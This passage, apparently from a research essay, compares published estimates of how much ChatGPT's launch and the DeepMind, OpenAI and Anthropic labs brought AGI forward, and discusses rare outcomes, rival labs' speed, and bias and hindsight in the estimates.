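| Only ChatGPT's launch is missing | 15 weeks | One sixth | 2.5 weeks |
| GPT-3 and RLHF are missing too | 2 years | One sixth | 17 weeks |
| Others are slower to replace them | 5 years | One sixth | 43 weeks |
| The whole delay carries over to AGI | 5 years | 1 | 5 years |

Changing the counterfactual multiplies the shift by seven, full pass-through multiplies it by six, and slower replacement by two and a half. The difference between seven and six isn't meaningful, because the two-year figure is a guess. If that figure were one year, the counterfactual would multiply the shift by three and a half and slower replacement by five. Pass-through, including the underlying question of chips and ideas, would still multiply it by six. So the counterfactual and the choice of date probably matter most, and replacement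 speed somewhat less.

### Rare, large effects

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates may differ mostly because of how they treated unlikely outcomes, though this explains little of the gap between estimates of weeks and estimates of years. A 10% chance of a two-year shift adds about 10 weeks to an average. Combined with a 90% chance of Christiano's 1–4 weeks, it gives an average of 11 to 14 weeks, well inside Habryka's range, which did allow for such a case. Christiano called his range an all-things-considered estimate, so he presumably gave such cases some weight too, but less.

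The larger figures are also hard to interpret because a less likely but much larger speedup can raise an average considerably. A commenter's estimate of "five years in expectation" for the safety community could come from a 70% chance of two years and a 30% chance of twelve. The reply that seems to be from Habryka gave about a 3% chance that the speedup was more than a decade. That chance adds at least three and a half months to the average, about the top of his original range for ChatGPT.

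Averages are the right measure for weighing harms against benefits. But an average that depends on a 3% or 10% chance is only as reliable as the estimator's ability to tell 3% from 1%, and nobody has much practice at that for events of this kind.

### The disagreements that remain

Christiano estimates that ChatGPT's launch brought AGI forward by two and a half weeks, and Habryka estimates twelve, so the remaining gap is about fivefold. They disagree about rare outcomes and about how directly the new money went towards AGI. Anthropic's critic may not be far from either of them. The critic's estimate of 3–5 months was based mostly on products coming out early. If AGI comes forward by a sixth as much as products do, as Christiano's estimate implies, the critic's figure becomes two to four weeks, or 6.5 to 11 weeks if AGI comes forward by half as much.

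For OpenAI's early bets and the date of a ChatGPT-like product, the critic's range is close to the Effective Altruism Forum essay's estimate, and Google's record suggests a somewhat lower figure. The commenter who estimated six months for Google was answering a narrower question. Estimates of how long Google would have hesitated still differ by a factor of two or three.

Estimates for all three labs range from zero to several decades, even though they all concern AGI. Differences in when the labs are assumed to be removed explain only part of this range. Karnofsky expected a slight slowdown and the commenter estimated 5–10 years, yet both were considering people or companies stopping around 2025.

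Karnofsky and the commenter imagined slightly different scenarios, since Karnofsky's had the companies carrying on without their worried staff. The bigger difference is that Karnofsky expected other determined companies to fill the gap, while the commenter saw no strong evidence that anyone outside the three labs was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. The commenter thought DeepSeek was largely following the leaders and Meta might be heading for a dead end.

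The disagreement is about how fast the rest of the field would move without the three labs. Suppose AGI is five years away with them at work. Without them, half the speed would delay AGI by five years and a third of the speed would delay it by ten, which is the commenter's range. At 90% of the speed, the delay would be under seven months, which many people would call slight. If AGI is only two years away, as in *AI 2027*, a delay of 5–10 years requires the rest of the field to move at between a sixth and three tenths of the speed.

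Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, so the other companies would be unlikely to start far behind. The finding is less informative about how fast they would move with nobody to follow. A sixth of the speed seems too low for companies with that much money and a method that works, but half isn't absurd. Their speed without a leader is probably the most important disagreement left, and the release record can't resolve it because they have always had leaders to follow.

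### How far to trust the figures

Only about a dozen people produced these estimates, and most of them posted on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, which share many users and ideas. Some were replying to each other, so when several agree that the labs shortened timelines by years, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their estimates independently.

Most of the people who made these estimates warned readers that they were guessing. Cottier's study is the only one with a documented method and interviews, so its number is the best supported, but that number is also one of the least directly related to the date of AGI. The study isn't entirely independent of the labs either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, gave feedback on it, which probably made it better informed.

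People with ties to the labs gave lower estimates than the labs' critics did. Both groups may have been defending their positions, but some people may have joined a lab because they already thought it had little effect on timelines. Critics have an interest too, because a campaign to slow AI down looks more worthwhile if individual companies matter. Averaging the two groups' estimates can't correct for bias, since nobody knows which group is more biased.

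Hindsight is another problem, because people made nearly all the estimates after ChatGPT had succeeded. Habryka argued that when effects vary enormously, people who look at the single biggest success may well underestimate it. That may be so, but people also credit famous successes with things that were already happening. Anthropic's critic said that ChatGPT was, "ex-post at least", not a typical product release, but OpenAI's staff couldn't be sure of that in November 2022. If one launch in ten has such an effect, the expected shift from deciding to launch is about a tenth of the shift that followed this time. The expected shift is the right number for judging the decision, although estimating how much time is left requires the actual shift.

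A survey could address several of these problems by giving everyone the same counterfactual, asking about the effect on AGI rather than on a product, and including AI researchers with no ties to the safety community. Existing surveys and forecasting questions cover when AGI will arrive, but none appears to cover how much sooner it will arrive because of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Forecasting sites have good reason not to ask this, because they could never check the answer. They could still ask what rivals will have achieved a year after a leading lab stops training, and settle the question if a lab ever does.

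Formal models are almost as scarce. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model connects progress to computing power, but it doesn't estimate how much computing power companies would have bought without OpenAI. Longterm Wiki comes closest, since it calls its assessment of Anthropic a model and attributes a number of months to racing. But that number can't replace a model that estimates where a missing lab's staff and money would have gone, how its rivals would have acted, and how those changes would have affected the date of AGI.
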